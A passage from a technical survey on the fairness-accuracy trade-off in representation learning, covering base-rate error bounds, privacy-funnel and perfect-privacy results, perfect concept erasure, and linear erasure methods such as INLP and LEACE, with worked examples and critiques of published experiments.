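Demographic parity makes the middle term zero, which proves the theorem.

No stronger bound holds in general. Zhao and Gordon give the case T = S, where a constant prediction satisfies parity and is wrong about everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the error rates add up to 1. In the applicant example, an employer who knows everyone's group and qualifications could accept exactly the qualified people in the weaker group and a quarter of the qualified people in the stronger one. Both groups then have a 20% acceptance rate, and the error rates are 0% in the weaker group and 60% in the stronger one. The theorem limits only the sum of the two error rates, but it follows that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap.

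### When the sensitive attribute is only partly hidden

If the predictor satisfies parity only approximately, the same proof gives a bound of |b₁ − b₀| minus the demographic parity gap. There is also a version for the embedding itself. Let V be the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. A decision computed from Z can't have a parity gap larger than V, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₁ − b₀| − V.

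V also determines the balanced accuracy of the best possible attacker, which is (1 + V)/2. With a base-rate gap of 20 points, the bound therefore falls to zero once an attacker can reach 60% balanced accuracy. In the two-bit example, the best embeddings meet the bound at every point of the trade-off curve, and their error sum is 0.6 at zero leakage.

Zhao and Gordon prove two more versions, using other distances that obey the triangle inequality. (The KL divergence doesn't.) The Jensen–Shannon divergence J between two distributions is the average KL divergence of each from their even mixture. Write J(T) for the divergence between the two groups' targets and J(Z) for the one between their embeddings. If J(Z) ≤ J(T), then

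e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ (√J(T) − √J(Z))².

When the groups are equally large, J(T) is I(S;T) and J(Z) is the leakage I(S;Z), so this version relates the error to the leakage in bits. The Hellinger version replaces √J with the Hellinger distance. The square of that distance is 1 − Σ√(p₀p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' probabilities.

At zero leakage these versions are weaker. In the two-bit example, the Jensen–Shannon bound is 0.139 instead of 0.6. But they can still be positive when the total variation bound is zero. Suppose the base rates are 0 and 20%, and Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 40% of one group and 60% of the other. V is then 0.2, the same as the base-rate gap, so the total variation bound is zero, while the Jensen–Shannon version still requires an error sum of at least 1.3 percentage points.

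### The Adult experiment

Zhao and Gordon tested the theorem on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women have a high income. They trained the same network without a discriminator and then with one, using four different weights on the discriminator's loss. The last column of the table shows the bound for approximate parity, which is 0.197 minus the parity gap.

| Weight | Overall error | Error sum | Difference in error rates | Parity gap | Bound on error sum |
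|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The error sum rises as the parity gap falls, as expected, but at the last point it is more than twice the bound. This is mainly because false positives and false negatives cancel in b₀ − b̂₀ in the first step of the proof, while both count towards e₀. The network without a discriminator labels about the right share of each group positive, so its bound is close to zero, but it misclassifies many people because a census record doesn't determine a person's income.

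The base rates also can't explain the final jump in error. Raising the penalty weight from 5 to 50 adds 0.065 to the error sum but reduces the parity gap by only 0.004. The heavier penalty probably damaged the network. At a weight of 50, women's error rate works out to 12.4%, which is worse than the 11.3% from predicting a low income for every woman.

The result is more encouraging with a weight of 5, which removes five-sixths of the parity gap and adds only 0.020 to the error sum.

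### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem sets a minimum for the total error, not for the error that parity adds. On Adult, exact parity requires an error sum of at least 0.197, but the unpenalised network's error sum is already 0.275. The theorem therefore doesn't show that parity reduces accuracy on this dataset. In the extreme case where the inputs contain no information about T, the best predictor gives everyone the same answer, so it satisfies parity with no loss of accuracy even though the bound is positive.

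The theorem also counts both groups equally, whatever their size. If a minority makes up 1% of the population and the base-rate gap is 60 points, a predictor can satisfy parity by being right about everyone in the majority and wrong about 60% of the minority, for an overall error of 0.6%. Overall accuracy would barely reflect the minority's errors. In general, the theorem guarantees only that the overall error is at least the smaller group's share times the base-rate gap, or about 6% on Adult.

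When base rates match, the bound is zero, but parity can still reduce accuracy. Suppose half the people in each of two equally large groups are qualified. Based on the inputs, half of group A have a 90% chance of being qualified and the other half have a 10% chance. In group B, five-sixths of the people have a 60% chance and the rest have none. The most accurate rule accepts everyone whose chance is above 50%, so it accepts half of group A and 83% of group B. Restoring parity with the least loss of accuracy means rejecting some of the people in group B with a 60% chance, which lowers accuracy in that group from 67% to 60%.

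### Does hiding the group equalise the error rates?

Zhao and Gordon also have a positive result, about accuracy parity, the condition that both groups have the same error rate. For a predictor that uses Z, they bound the difference in error rates by

|e₀ − e₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + V + D.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the error rates of the best possible rule for each group, and D is how often those two rules disagree in the group where they disagree less. The proof replaces the true labels in each group with that group's best rule, which changes the error rates by at most n₀ and n₁. It then swaps one group's rule for the other's, which changes the error rate by at most D, and one group's distribution of embeddings for the other's, which changes it by at most V. Hiding S makes V zero, so if the same rule also works almost perfectly in both groups, the groups' error rates must be close.

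That condition is hard to satisfy when base rates differ. By the same steps, the base-rate gap is at most n₀ + n₁ + V + D, since the groups can have different shares of positives only if their labels are noisy, their best rules disagree or their embeddings differ. The result therefore cannot guarantee a difference in error rates smaller than the base-rate gap, which is 0.197 on Adult. The difference there was already 0.115 without any penalty. Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing as the weight increases, but it stayed between 0.106 and 0.116 and rose again at the end.

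### Targets that are numbers

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the theorem to targets such as salary or grade average by replacing the base-rate gap with the Wasserstein distance. For two groups of equal size, we can compute this distance by sorting each group by T, pairing people of the same rank, and averaging the absolute differences in T within the pairs. The general version, W_p, averages the pth powers of these differences and takes the pth root. If predictions are independent of S and each group's prediction errors are averaged in the same way, the two averages add up to at least W_p.

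The proof has the same two steps. First, pairing each person's true value with their own prediction is one way of matching the two distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest error that any matching can give, so it can't exceed the prediction error. The triangle inequality then gives the lower bound on the sum of the two groups' errors. With p = 1, the two mean absolute errors add up to at least the difference between the groups' average targets, which for a yes-or-no target is again the base-rate gap.

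Zhao's example of a case that meets the bound also shows the bound's main weakness. X is a standard Gaussian with the same distribution in both groups, and T is X − 1 in one group and X + 1 in the other. The distance W₂ is 2, and predicting T̂ = X gives a root-mean-square error of 1 in each group. But X is independent of S, so every predictor that uses only X satisfies parity, and requiring parity causes none of this error.

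Zhao also gives a bound on the excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best predictor for each group. The two groups' excess errors add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between their best predictions, minus twice the sum of the best predictors' own errors, minus the distance that remains between the groups' actual predictions. Excess error is closer to what people mean by lost accuracy, but the best predictors' errors are often too large for the bound to be useful. If we treat the unpenalised Adult network as the best predictor, twice the sum of its errors is 0.55, while the distance between the best predictions is only 0.189, so the bound is negative.

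In Zhao's experiment on records of law students, moving closer to parity caused almost no loss of accuracy. As the weight on a Wasserstein penalty rose to 10, the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions of predictions fell from 0.296 to 0.048. The error sum was 0.069 both without the penalty and at the highest weight. It was lower, at 0.059, at a weight of 1, which Zhao attributes to the training method also reducing overfitting as a side effect.

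### The region of achievable pairs

In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) describe which pairs of utility I(T;Z) and leakage I(S;Z) an encoder can reach, rather than the error sum of a single predictor. They assume that S and T are binary and that the input determines both.

Plot utility from left to right and leakage from bottom to top. All achievable pairs lie in a rectangle of width H(T) and height H(S). The ideal is the bottom right corner. The bottom edge, where nothing leaks, is achievable up to a utility of

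H(T) − |b₁ − b₀| H(S),

and the right edge, where the embedding keeps all of T, is achievable down to a leakage of I(S;T).

To see why the base-rate gap appears in the first expression, let a₀ and a₁ be the shares of each group with T = 1 at one value z of the embedding. If Z is independent of S, both groups are present in their usual proportions at every z, and a₀ and a₁ average out to b₀ and b₁. The entropy of T is concave in a₀ and a₁, so its average is lowest when both are always 0 or 1. T is then certain where a₀ and a₁ are equal, and has entropy H(S) where they differ, because each group has a different value of T. They must differ for at least a share |b₁ − b₀| of the population, and a well-chosen encoder can achieve this minimum.

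In the two-bit example the formula gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits, the same value as the exact curve. Swapping the roles of S and T gives two more points, on the top and left edges. A randomised encoder can reach every point in the hexagon whose corners are these four points, the origin and the top right corner. The full reachable region can be larger. In the two-bit example, at 0.8 bits of utility, the edge of the hexagon is at 0.185 bits of leakage, but the best encoder leaks only 0.151 bits.

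The expression also implies that an embedding with no leakage has a cross-entropy loss on T of at least |b₁ − b₀| H(S), about 0.18 bits on Adult. When the inputs don't determine T, some loss is unavoidable. Contrary to a footnote, parity doesn't always add |b₁ − b₀| H(S) to that loss, because it again adds nothing when the inputs are uninformative.

The same assumption undermines the paper's test on Adult. Zhao and colleagues estimate that an encoder could keep 0.628 bits of utility with no leakage, or all of T with 0.037 bits of leakage. An ordinary network had 0.216 bits of utility and 0.092 bits of leakage, and one with adversarial training had 0.202 and 0.068. They conclude that both networks, and two simpler encoders, are strictly suboptimal. But Adult's inputs leave a lot of doubt about income, so it may be impossible for any encoder to get near those corner points.

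For numerical S and T and squared error, they derive the whole frontier, which is exact when the features are Gaussian. Let c be the correlation between S and T, and let α be the share of the variance of S that the best predictor can explain from Z. The largest share of the variance of T that Z can explain simplifies to

(√((1 − c²)(1 − α)) + |c|√α)², for α up to c².

When S and T have a correlation of 0.6, an embedding that explains none of the variance of S can explain at most 64% of the variance of T. If the embedding is allowed to explain 10% of the variance of S, this limit rises to 90%, and at 36% it can explain all the variance of T. As in the two-bit example, accuracy falls fastest as the last of the leakage is removed.

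### Refinements from 2026

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, replace the error rate with a measure of how much a predictor actually knows. For a yes-or-no decision, this signal is the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate, which are the shares of truly positive and truly negative people that it labels positive. A constant answer has a signal of zero. Let Δ be the parity gap, and let G be the larger of the gaps between the groups' true positive rates and between their false positive rates. Then in each group

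signal ≤ (Δ + G) / |b₁ − b₀|.

This follows from writing each group's rate of positive predictions as its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share of the group times its false positive rate. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives three terms. Two come from the gaps in true and false positive rates and add up to at most G, and the third is the base-rate gap times the signal. The third term is zero for a predictor with no signal, so such a predictor no longer incurs a penalty, which removes the oddest feature of the 2019 bound.

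The inequality also shows where accuracy is lost when parity holds. In the two-bit example at zero leakage, the predictor labels half of each group positive if it flips a coin whenever the encoder sends a blank. It finds every truly positive person in the group with the low base rate but only 62.5% of them in the other group. G is then 0.375, and the signal is 0.625 in both groups, which equals the limit.

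They compared this limit with three kinds of fair encoder on Adult, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants and Californian income data. Most encoders fell well below it. Randomised thresholds, chosen separately for each group by linear programming, followed the limit closely until further signal required unequal true or false positive rates. This doesn't quite prove that the encoders were badly trained, because the thresholds depend on each person's group, which a predictor given only the embedding can't use.

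Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured the loss in accuracy on seven tasks, two of which use chest X-rays. To widen the base-rate gaps, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group that already had fewer (women, in the X-ray tasks). They then trained encoders to give both groups the same distribution of embeddings. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

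| Task | Target AUROC, before and after | Parity gap, before and after | Attacker's AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.40, 0.04 | 0.93, 0.58 |
| Dutch census | 0.90, 0.71 | 0.30, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.52 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.43, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.55 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.68 | 0.07, 0.01 | 0.63, 0.52 |
| COMPAS | 0.71, 0.64 | 0.21, 0.02 | 0.68, 0.56 |
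| X-ray, edema | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.64 |

The losses on the tables of personal records are much larger than in the 2019 experiment. The X-ray tasks lost almost nothing, but their embeddings also leaked the most afterwards. Parikh and colleagues attribute the losses to the error-sum bound. The bound is probably only part of the explanation, since it doesn't determine how much an already imperfect score will worsen. Matching the groups only within each target class reduced scores by at most 0.03. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that the lower bound disappears in that case.

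Parikh and colleagues also note that hiding S in one population doesn't hide it in another. Each group's distribution of embeddings is a mixture of its positive and negative members, so a change in base rates changes the mixture even if the encoder stays the same. They trained encoders on data with equal base rates, where the parity gap was 0.02. The gap rose to 0.19 when they tested the same encoders on data with three-quarters of one group's positive examples removed.

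### Is the lost accuracy real?

All of these results measure accuracy against the recorded labels, which may be biased. Suppose half of each group is truly qualified, but past assessors marked 40% of the qualified people in one group as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%. A predictor that identifies exactly the truly qualified people satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes. But when measured against the records, its error rates in the two groups add up to 20 points, the theorem's minimum, entirely because of the labeling errors.

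In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) make a related argument about biased features. They assume that the labels are correct but the features are noisier for a disadvantaged group, which makes its qualified and unqualified members harder to separate. Their fairness criterion is equal opportunity, which requires the same false negative rate in both groups.

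In their example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4, so the most accurate pass mark is 2, which fails 2.3% of the qualified. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the most accurate pass mark is 2.5, which fails 6.7% of the qualified. Lowering it to 2 equalises the false negative rates but passes 15.9% of the unqualified, raising the group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%. If a fairer exam gave the second group the same averages as the first, a pass mark of 2 would be the most accurate for both groups.

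Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal distributions always exist when one group is harder to separate, and conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against ideal data. As a practical remedy, they suggest collecting more informative features. In the example, adding a second test whose averages differ by 1 would reduce the share of unqualified people who pass under the fair rule from 15.9% to 12.3%.

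The argument is persuasive where there is independent evidence of bias, but the existence proof doesn't provide that evidence. It shows that ideal distributions exist for any two groups that differ in separability, whether the cause is discrimination or something harmless. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that these distributions aren't unique, and they assume that both groups would be equally easy to separate in the ideal world. Base rates are equal in their example, so it is another case of accuracy loss that the base-rate theorem doesn't cover, and it doesn't contradict the theorem.

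Zhao replies that the lower bounds don't contradict this line of work, because they make no assumption about where the data came from and hold for whichever labels we choose. If the true base rates are equal, the bound computed from them is zero, but if they differ, the bound applies to the true labels too. Parikh and colleagues mention breast cancer, which is far rarer in men. Correcting the records would not make its base rates equal, and a screening system that had to flag men and women at the same rate would miss cancers in women or raise false alarms in men.

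## How much information can survive when nothing about the sensitive attribute may remain?

When the base rates of T differ across values of S, an embedding that leaks nothing about S has to lose some information about T. When the target isn't known in advance, the goal is instead to remove all information about S and keep as much as possible about the whole input X.

### The funnel function

Let G(u) be the smallest leakage of any encoder whose embedding keeps at least u bits about the input:

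G(u) = min I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ u.

This is the privacy funnel written as a curve. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) proves that, if X has finitely many values, the curve lies between two lines:

max(0, u − H(X|S)) ≤ G(u) ≤ u I(S;X) / H(X).

The lower line follows from the identity I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S). The first term on the right is at least u. The second is at most H(X|S), the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known. The upper line comes from a crude encoder that outputs X itself with probability u/H(X) and a blank otherwise. It keeps u bits about X and leaks a fraction u/H(X) of I(S;X).

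If G(u) = 0, the lower bound gives u ≤ H(X|S). An embedding with no leakage therefore keeps at most H(X|S) bits about the input, and it reaches this limit exactly when S and Z together determine X. The limit equals H(X) − I(S;X). When S has two classes, I(S;X) is at most one bit, which is a small loss for a high-entropy input.

In the two-bit example, where X = (S, T) and the bits agree 80% of the time, the ceiling is 0.722 bits. The lower line is exact whenever the input consists of S and something independent of S, which here is the agreement bit, recording whether T agrees with S. The agreement bit lies on this line with no leakage, and so does Z = T, which carries 1 bit about X and leaks 0.278 bits. The upper line is exact when S determines X, because every bit about the input is then also a bit about S.

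### When can anything survive?

Information theorists call zero leakage perfect privacy. Whether a useful embedding can achieve it depends on which inputs share an output. Nothing leaks if, among the people who receive any given output z, each value of the sensitive attribute S is as common as in the population.

Suppose X has only two values, and S = 1 for 70% of the people with the first value and 40% of those with the second. If Z must contain no information about S, the share of people with S = 1 must be the same for every output. Only one mix of the two X values gives that share, so every output must have the same mix, and Z contains no information about X. With a third value of X, different mixes can give the same share, so Z can contain some information about X.

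Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) state in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* that an embedding with no leakage can carry information about X if and only if the vectors of probabilities p(s|x), one for each input x, are linearly dependent. These vectors are always linearly dependent when X has more possible values than S, so photographs easily meet the condition.

Calmon and colleagues express the same condition through principal inertia components, which break the dependence between X and S into separate patterns. The first component is the squared correlation of the most strongly correlated pair of functions, one of X and one of S. Each later component is defined the same way, using only functions uncorrelated with those in earlier pairs, until the variable with fewer values has no new functions left. If the smallest component is zero, or if X has more values than S, some non-constant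 function f(X) averages zero in every group.

The encoder can use that function to build an embedding. It outputs Z = 1 with probability ½ + εf(x) and Z = 0 otherwise, where ε is small enough to keep the probability between 0 and 1. In every group,

P(Z = 1 | S = s) = ½ + ε E[f(X) | S = s] = ½,

so Z is independent of S but still depends on X. In the two-bit example, f could be 0.2 when S and T agree and −0.8 when they differ. Its average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 in both groups, and the resulting Z is a noisy copy of the agreement bit.

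### What the encoder sees

Now suppose the encoder in the two-bit example receives only T. It outputs Z = 1 with probability q₁ when T = 1 and q₀ when T = 0. The probability of Z = 1 then differs between the two groups by 0.6(q₁ − q₀). Zero leakage requires q₁ = q₀, which means Z is independent of T.

An encoder given both T and S can keep 0.4 bits about T without leaking anything about S. It does this by sometimes withholding T when T matches S, which requires access to S. For an encoder given only T, the funnel function is the upper line, G(u) = 0.278u, so halving the information about T only halves the leakage. Withholding S from an encoder as a precaution can therefore make it impossible to remove S from the embedding without removing everything else.

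Rassouli and Gündüz prove a similar result for an input X and a sensitive attribute S that are jointly Gaussian and correlated. An encoder that sees only X can keep no information about X at zero leakage. For each value of X, S follows a bell curve of the same width, so the distribution of S among people with a given output is a blurred copy of their distribution of X. This blurring is mathematically reversible, so if every output has the same distribution of S, every output must also have the same distribution of X. An encoder that also sees S can subtract the part of X that S predicts and output the remainder, which is independent of S.

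Combining many people's records can also reduce leakage, though the information that survives may not be useful. Calmon and colleagues show that for n independent records, the smallest component is its value for one record raised to the nth power. For an encoder that sees only T, that value is 0.36, the square of the correlation between S and T. Suppose this encoder receives the targets of ten people and outputs whether an odd or even number of them are 1. The output carries one full bit about the ten targets together and leaks only about 0.00003 bits about the ten sensitive attributes, but it doesn't help predict any one person's target.

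### Computing the best embedding

Rassouli and Gündüz also show how to find the embedding that keeps the most information about X at zero leakage. In their example, S is binary and X has four values:

| Value of X | Probability | Share with S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |

Overall, 46.25% of people have S = 1, so every output must have a mix of inputs with that same share. The most informative mixes combine just two inputs, one with a share above 46.25% and one with a share below it. For instance, 67.5% of value 1 and 32.5% of value 2 gives the right share. There are four such mixes, and a linear program finds how often the encoder should use each. The best embedding uses three of them and keeps 0.906 bits of the input's 1.75. It doesn't reach the ceiling of 1.622 bits, because every value of X occurs in both groups, so knowing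 S and Z still leaves some doubt about X. (Rassouli and Gündüz print H(X|S) as 1.306 bits, but their own probabilities give 1.622.)

The answer depends on how utility is measured. If the goal is to minimize the squared error in reconstructing the number X, the best embedding replaces one of the three mixes with the fourth.

A linear program is easy to solve if the list of mixes is short, but the list can become very long. With 1,000 inputs, there are at most about 500,000 candidate mixes for two groups, but there can be over 10¹⁵ for six. Once some leakage is allowed, the problem is no longer a linear program. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can solve the privacy funnel in general unless P = NP.

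### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) applies this theory to concept erasure, which removes an attribute from existing embeddings. The input X is now the original embedding, and Z is the erased one. The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible embeddings and that none occurs in more than one group, so X determines S.

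The easiest case is when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning that they have the same probabilities but assign them to different embeddings. The eraser matches equally probable embeddings across groups and gives all the members of a match the same output. Each output is then equally common in every group, so nothing leaks. Anyone who knows both the output and the group can recover the original embedding, so Z reaches the ceiling of H(X|S) bits. The two-bit example fits this case because (0,0) and (1,1) each make up 80% of their group, and (0,1) and (1,0) each make up 20%. The eraser therefore outputs the agreement bit.

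When the distributions are not permutations of each other, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues choose a single output distribution Q for all groups. For each group, they then look for the minimum entropy coupling, which is the joint distribution of embeddings and outputs with the least entropy. This makes the output as informative as possible about the embedding for the chosen Q. Finding the coupling exactly is NP-hard, but a fast greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. They try each group's own distribution and the result of a numerical search as candidates for Q. They leave the best choice of Q as an open problem and say that the ceiling cannot be reached in this case.

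The ceiling is in fact always within reach under their assumptions, if the eraser may use randomness and enough different outputs. Suppose two equally large groups have two embeddings each. In the first group, a and b have probabilities of 50% each, and in the second, c and d have 80% and 20%. Use three outputs with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%:

| Output | Probability in each group | Embedding in the first group | Embedding in the second group |
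|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | a | c |
| 2 | 30% | b | c |
| 3 | 20% | b | d |

For example, the eraser always turns a into output 1 but picks output 2 or 3 at random for b. Each output is equally common in both groups, and the output and the group together determine the embedding. Z therefore leaks nothing about the group and keeps the full H(X|S) = 0.861 bits. If Q must be one of the two groups' own distributions, the best eraser keeps only 0.618 bits.

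This method works for any number of groups. It lays each group's probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and starts a new output wherever any group has a boundary. This is a simple version of the functional representation lemma. The argument that the ceiling cannot be reached relies on each embedding having only one possible output, but the method for unequal distributions is random.

### Tests of perfect erasure

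Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data with two groups of 10,000 three-dimensional points. When the groups' distributions were permutations of each other, the method removed all measurable information about the group and kept as much information about the input as the theory allows. When they weren't, leakage was still zero, but the method kept less than the theoretical maximum. Two linear erasers kept a lot of information about the input but leaked the group, while two nonlinear ones hid the group but lost much of the other information.

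The tests on real embeddings removed gender from GloVe word embeddings and religion from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embeddings of online comments. Leakage was much lower than with the other erasers, and a network could reconstruct the original embeddings about as well as after nonlinear erasure. A model that used the erased embeddings to rate the toxicity of comments was much closer to demographic parity, with only a small increase in error.

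The guarantee of zero leakage doesn't carry over to real data. It requires the exact probability of every embedding in each group, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate from samples of vectors with up to 3,072 dimensions. If the estimates are off, the groups' outputs differ slightly, and a total variation distance of 0.1 between them lets the best attacker reach 55% balanced accuracy. The guarantee also assumes a finite set of embeddings. This is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary, as with GloVe, but new comments keep producing embeddings outside the original set, and the theory doesn't define an output for them.

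The finite ceiling also depends on that assumption. Rassouli and Gündüz give an example in which X is a real number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0 and 2 in the other. The digits after the decimal point have the same distribution in both groups, so an encoder can output any number of them without leaking anything about the group, and the information it keeps about X has no upper limit.

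### Keeping the input or keeping the target

A large I(X;Z) doesn't guarantee that Z is useful for a particular task. Razeghi and colleagues call the problem supervised when the encoder is designed for a known target and unsupervised when it is designed to preserve X as a whole. The funnel and the perfect erasure functions are unsupervised.

In the two-bit example, the agreement bit leaks nothing about S and reaches the ceiling of 0.722 bits about the input, but it carries no information about T. The encoder designed for T also leaks nothing about S, and it keeps 0.4 bits about T. It sometimes sends a blank instead of T, but only when the two bits agree, so someone who knows S can always work out T from the output. This encoder therefore also keeps 0.722 bits about the input. Both encoders are optimal for the funnel, even though only the second helps predict T.

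The same thing can happen with much richer inputs. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 job applicants, with 800 qualified in the first group and 200 in the second, and each applicant has a unique embedding. A perfect eraser can pair each applicant in the first group with one in the second and output only the pair's number. However the applicants are paired, the output reveals nothing about the group and keeps 9.97 of the 10.97 bits needed to identify an applicant. But how much it reveals about who is qualified depends on the pairing.

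| How the eraser pairs applicants | I(X;Z) | I(T;Z) | Best accuracy on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| qualified with unqualified | 9.97 | 0 | 50% |
| at random | 9.97 | 0.32 | 66% |
| same qualification where possible | 9.97 | 0.4 | 70% |

If both members of a pair are qualified, or both are unqualified, the pair number reveals their qualification. A predictor can only guess which member is qualified when just one of them is. At most 200 pairs can consist of two qualified people and 200 of two unqualified people, so at least 600 of the 1,000 pairs are mixed. This minimum share of 60% equals the 60-point gap in base rates.

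Ignoring the target can lose even more information when the base rates are equal. If half of each group is qualified, pairing by qualification preserves the full bit about T, while random pairing preserves only half a bit. An organisation that erases S before it knows the target can therefore lose information unnecessarily, and no later processing of Z can recover it.

### The bottleneck under perfect privacy

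Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, study the supervised problem with a limit on the size of the embedding. Their encoder maximises

I(T;Z) subject to I(S;Z) = 0 and I(X;Z) ≤ R.

A useful solution exists if some change in the mix of inputs alters the distribution of T but leaves the distribution of S unchanged. Having more inputs than sensitive classes is therefore no longer enough. The published condition is stricter than necessary because it also requires this change to be perpendicular to every change that leaves T's distribution the same.

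If R is large, the limit has no effect, and a linear program again finds the best encoder. The limit matters only below a critical rate, the least information about X that an embedding needs to reach the highest possible utility at zero leakage. In the two-bit example this rate is 0.722 bits, because an embedding can keep 0.4 bits about T without leakage only if S and Z together determine T, and hence the whole input.

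Below the critical rate, the problem is neither linear nor convex. Zhong and colleagues developed a solver that imposes zero leakage as a constraint instead of penalizing it. This avoids the search for a trade-off parameter, which in the two-bit example has no finite value that removes all the leakage. They prove that the solver converges to a point that satisfies the constraints and the conditions for an optimum up to a small error, though that point isn't necessarily the best encoder.

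Their numerical test uses an input with four equally likely values, for which the probability that T = 1 is 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%, respectively. The sensitive attribute S depends only on whether the input is one of the first two values or one of the last two. The solver's embeddings leaked nothing about S beyond rounding error, and their utility was only slightly below that of ordinary bottleneck methods, which ignore S. Zhong and colleagues conclude that perfect privacy reduces utility moderately for this distribution.

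The test was easy, however. The best embedding without leakage merges the input's first value with its third and its second with its fourth, and it keeps 0.039 of the 0.050 bits that the input carries about T. The solver's embeddings had two possible values, and no two-valued embedding can carry more information about T than this one, even if it leaks information about S. At the highest rates, a two-valued embedding can therefore hide S without losing any information about T. The test provides little evidence about cases where S and T are strongly correlated, or about inputs as complex as photographs, for which the solver would need the probability of every possible input.

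## What do linear and nonlinear erasure methods remove, and at what cost?

Organisations often use embeddings from an encoder that they can't retrain. Concept erasure converts a finished embedding X into a new embedding Z that should no longer reveal the sensitive attribute S. Perfect erasure functions can hide S completely, but they need the exact probability of every embedding in every group, whereas practical methods need only a labelled sample. Linear methods protect against attackers who use weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates, and they usually reduce accuracy on the target attribute only slightly. Nonlinear methods try to protect against every attacker and have reduced accuracy much more, though some of that loss is avoidable.

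### Deleting directions one at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute S and deletes the direction in the embedding that the classifier uses. It repeats both steps until linear classifiers can no longer predict S.

INLP can delete the target attribute along with the sensitive one. In the two-bit example, S and T agree 80% of the time. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate for each bit, equal to +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The first classifier predicts S from S's coordinate, so INLP deletes that coordinate. The next classifier can still predict S from T's coordinate with 80% accuracy, so INLP deletes that one too, and the embedding no longer contains any information about either bit.

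In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to try to remove each word's part of speech, which has 18 classes, from the 768-dimensional embeddings of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common class. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted only 17 dimensions.

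### Linear guardedness means equal group means

LEACE relies on a theorem that linear guardedness holds exactly when all groups have the same mean embedding. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of S has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The theorem covers every convex loss, including cross-entropy and squared error.

Suppose first that every group has the same mean embedding. A linear predictor's average score in a group depends only on that mean, so it is the same in every group. Because the loss is convex, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score (Jensen's inequality), so giving everyone that score is at least as good as using the linear predictor.

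Now suppose that S is binary and the means μ₀ and μ₁ differ. Start from the best constant guess and add a small weight vector w. To first order, the cross-entropy falls by w · Cov(Z,S), where

Cov(Z,S) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

and π is the share of people with S = 1. This covariance isn't zero, so some w does better than the constant guess.

A linear eraser therefore has to delete the directions in which the group means differ. Two groups have one such direction and 18 groups have at most 17, which is why LEACE needed to delete so few dimensions.

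### The smallest possible change

Many linear maps make the group means equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X, μ its mean and W = Σ^(−1/2) the whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. Then

Z = X − W⁻¹ Π W (X − μ),

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W Cov(X,S). LEACE whitens the embedding, finds the part that covaries with S, reverses the whitening of that part and subtracts it.

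For a binary S there is an equivalent recipe that is easier to follow. Fit a least-squares regression that predicts S from X, and let ŝ be the prediction minus its average. Then

Z = X − Cov(X,S) ŝ / Var(ŝ).

This amounts to regressing every coordinate of X on ŝ and keeping the residuals.

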